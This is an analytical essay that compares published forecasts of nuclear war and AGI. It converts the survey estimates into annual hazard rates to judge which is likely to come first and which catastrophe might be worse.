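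Both sides can use the false alarms as evidence, since errors keep happening but none has led to a launch. Suppose there have been ten serious alarms. If each had a 1% chance of starting a war, the world had about a 90% chance of avoiding war through all ten. If each had a 5% chance, that figure falls to about 60%. The record fits both assumptions fairly well, although the second makes false alarms five times as dangerous.

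### Forecasts of nuclear war

The largest survey of nuclear specialists is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) for the Forecasting Research Institute. In the spring of 2024, they asked specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

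| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| The public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Participants who gave high estimates mentioned conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low estimates trusted deterrence, and some thought 10 million deaths would require attacks on major cities, which they considered unlikely.

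The experts typically gave a 20–25% chance that conflict between Russia and NATO would be the main cause of a catastrophe, if one happened, and a 10–15% chance that conflict between China and the United States would be. Conflict involving the three largest nuclear powers therefore accounted for only about a third of the 5% risk. Most of the rest came from India and Pakistan, the Korean peninsula, and Israel and Iran.

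The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and said that an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe and that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. Neither a summit between rivals nor learning that missile submarines had become easier to detect would change the median forecast of that risk. The median expert thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear powers would cut the risk by a quarter.

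The survey took place before New START expired, so the experts might give a higher figure today. Their accuracy is also hard to judge. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from predictions one to six months ahead. They also describe a 2005 survey in which 79 security specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but the forecast implied an 80% chance of that outcome, so it is weak evidence about whether the specialists were right.

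Professional forecasters put a 0.35% chance on a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022). Gross suggests about 2% a year. He doubled estimates of 1% a year for the period after the Cold War because relations and arms control have deteriorated, but said in an interview reported by NDTV that this was "not a rigorous estimate".

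The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026) turned Gross's figure into a headline that civilisation has a "half-life" of 34 years. A risk of 2% a year does imply about a 50% chance of nuclear war within 34 years, and an average wait of 50 years. Both figures are only as reliable as the 2% estimate. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* concludes that such estimates rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

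### Why the Doomsday Clock is not a probability

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project scientists, has published its Doomsday Clock since 1947. In January 2026 it moved the clock to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest ever. A panel of experts sets the clock by judgement, and the setting is not the probability of a particular event within a given period. It also combines the threat of nuclear war with those from climate change, biology and AI.

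The Doomsday Clock is a warning to the public, and no formula converts its seconds into a percentage. It stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and 85 seconds in 2026, but this does not mean that disaster has become twelve times as likely. The clock stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis, when the risk of nuclear war was probably at its highest. Nobody could check later whether 85 seconds had been too many or too few.

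### Forecasts of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In April and May 2026 it asked them about an AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the useful tasks better than 90% of professionals. The system had to be for sale, at no more than five times the cost of a human doing the same work.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AGI existed. If this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 if it happened.

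*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of forecasts by its 339 experts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. In January 2025, those company leaders gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. They know most about the next generation of AI, but they did not define AGI clearly and they benefit when investors believe it is close.

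The panel may be too cautious. In the same 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the research group METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also found that AI had outpaced most forecasters' expectations on benchmarks. But software tests cover much less than the full range of office jobs, so fast progress on them does not show equally fast progress toward AGI.

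Individual forecasters also change their minds quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the best known, pushed their predicted dates for AGI back in 2025 and then moved them earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*. FutureSearch attributes the second change to rapid progress at Anthropic.

In late 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries about both AGI and nuclear weapons (*Global Foresight 2036*). Its *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports that 58% expected AGI by 2036 and 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon by then.

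These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If all 447 had put the chance of nuclear use at 40%, none of them would have expected it, and the result would have been 0% instead of 22%. A year earlier, 48% had expected nuclear use. The danger probably did not halve in that time, so many respondents may have lowered their estimates from just above 50% to just below it.

### Which might come first

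Converting forecasts to annual hazard rates makes it possible to compare those with different end dates. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is constant, a forecast probability p over T years corresponds to a hazard rate of −ln(1 − p)/T. The nuclear experts' 5% over about 21 years gives 0.24% a year, and the AI experts' 40% over 24 years gives 2.1% a year.

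Let n be the rate for nuclear war and s the rate for AGI. In any year there is roughly a chance n of nuclear war and a chance s of AGI. Years when neither happens do not affect which comes first, so only the first year with an event matters. In that year the odds are n to s, and the chance that nuclear war comes first is:

n/(n + s)

If the annual chance is 0.24% for nuclear war and 2.1% for AGI, the chance that nuclear war comes first is about 10%, with no time limit. By 2050, there would be a 39% chance that AGI had come first, just under a 5% chance that nuclear war had, and a 57% chance that neither had happened.

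Laplace's rule of succession gives a much higher rate of nuclear use. Under this rule, the chance of an event in the next trial is the number of times it has happened plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. Nuclear weapons were not used in war in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026, so the estimate for the next year is 1/83, or 1.2%. At that rate, the chance that nuclear use comes before AGI is about 36%.

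The table compares five nuclear rates with two for AGI. The slower AGI rate, 2.1%, comes from the 2026 panel. The faster one, 6.9%, is based on an even chance of AGI within ten years, because Rendall and colleagues note that many experts now expect it within a decade.

| Nuclear forecast | Rate per year | Chance it comes first, AGI at 2.1% | Chance it comes first, AGI at 6.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 2% | 1% |
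| Nuclear experts, 10 million deaths | 0.24% | 10% | 3% |
| Metaculus, full-scale war | 0.35% | 14% | 5% |
| Rule of succession, any use in war | 1.2% | 36% | 15% |
| Gross, nuclear war | 2% | 49% | 22% |

AGI is more likely than nuclear war to come first in every case, though the chances are almost even when Gross's estimate is combined with the slower AI forecast. The company leaders' forecast of January 2025 implies about a 14% chance of AGI each year. Combined with the experts' nuclear rate, that would put the chance of nuclear war coming first below 2%.

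The rule of succession is a useful check on experts who may share the same biases, but it ignores everything except the number of years. Applied to AGI, which researchers have pursued since about 1956, it gives a 1.4% chance per year, which makes AGI and nuclear war nearly equally likely to come first. Few people would accept that figure, because it would have been almost the same if AI had made no progress since the 1950s.

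The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 forecasters about nuclear war, AI and other dangers. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2050, and a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by then that AGI existed. Both forecasts are lower than the later expert ones, but together they imply a 7% chance that nuclear war comes first, which is similar to the result of the two more recent surveys.

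### What the formula leaves out

The rows of the table describe different events. The rule-of-succession estimate would count a single nuclear weapon used against a ship, while the experts' survey counts only events that kill at least 10 million people. The survey also includes events other than a nuclear war between the three largest powers. If a war between those powers accounts for a third of the risk, n falls to about 0.08%, and the chance that it comes before AGI falls from 10% to 4%.

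Superintelligence should take longer than AGI, which leaves more time for a nuclear war to happen first. The 2026 panel did not give a date for superintelligence, but it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, experts gave an 11% chance of the top level, where AI would matter as much as the rise of humans. If that level roughly corresponds to superintelligence, the annual chance of superintelligence, s, is about 0.8%. Under the experts' nuclear forecast, the chance that nuclear war comes first would then be about 22%. Using the 1.2% annual rate for any nuclear use instead would raise this to nearly 60%.

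Real rates also change over time. For AGI, a constant rate fits the panel's answers well, since 2.1% a year implies a 79% chance by 2100 and the panel said 80%. It fits nuclear war less well because the danger is probably low in most years and much higher in a crisis. If a crisis over Taiwan comes before 2030, much of the nuclear risk will fall in the years when AGI is least likely to have arrived.

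The formula also treats the two events as independent, although a war over Taiwan would both raise the risk of nuclear war and slow AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that such a war could begin before either government takes AGI seriously. The experts expected a Taiwan war to double the nuclear rate. If it also halved the AGI rate, which is an invented figure, the chance of nuclear war coming first would rise from 10% to 31%.

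The race could also cause a nuclear war. Suppose that whenever a country is about to reach AGI, there is a 5% chance that a rival's response leads to nuclear war first. With the AGI rate from the 2026 panel, the chance that nuclear war comes first rises from 10% to about 15%. With the faster rate, it rises from 3% to 8%, so more than half of the danger would come from the race. Faster AI progress leaves less time for an unrelated nuclear war, but it does not reduce the risk of one caused by the race.

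The AI forecasts cover AGI from any cause, so a high figure is only weak evidence that great-power rivalry will produce it.

### Likelier, sooner and worse

AGI may well come sooner than nuclear war and still be less likely to cause a catastrophe. The nuclear experts' rate implies about a 6% chance of 10 million deaths by 2050, and the panel gives about a 40% chance of AGI by then. On these figures, AGI is the greater danger only if its arrival would carry more than about a one-in-seven chance of killing 10 million people. Many AI researchers put the risk near or above that level. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

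In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The medians for slow and rapid AI progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The table compares them with the 2022 tournament's forecasts of the probability that nuclear weapons would reduce the population by at least 10%.

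| Catastrophe | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, if progress to 2030 is slow | 1% | 2% |
| AI, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 5% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons, 12 experts in 2022 | 3.4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons, 88 superforecasters in 2022 | 1.8% | 4% |

Both groups consider nuclear war the more likely catastrophe if AI progress is slow, and AI the more likely one if it is rapid. These cases can be combined by assuming that progress will be either slow or rapid. AI is then the more likely catastrophe by 2050 if the chance of rapid progress is above 60%, using the experts' nuclear forecast, or above 20%, using the superforecasters'.

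The comparison is rough because the groups answered different questions four years apart, and only 12 experts gave the nuclear forecast. The categories may also overlap, because a nuclear war that began with an AI mistake could count in both. Some panellists thought AI would play a part in almost any future disaster.

The wording of such questions can greatly change the estimates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) cites a case in which different wording moved an estimate of human extinction from 5% to one in 15 million. It also argues that the institute's slowest scenario for 2030 already described something close to AGI. If the 2026 panel had a similar scenario in mind, its estimates of 1% and 2% may overstate the danger under truly slow progress.

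Which catastrophe would be worse depends on how many people it kills and whether humanity could recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing 500 million people and AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion. Nuclear war is five times as likely, but its expected death toll is 25 million, compared with 82 million for AI. Counting the generations that would never be born widens the gap. Nuclear war would have the higher expected death toll if the chance of AI killing everyone were below about 0.3%, and the forecasts are not precise enough to rule that out.
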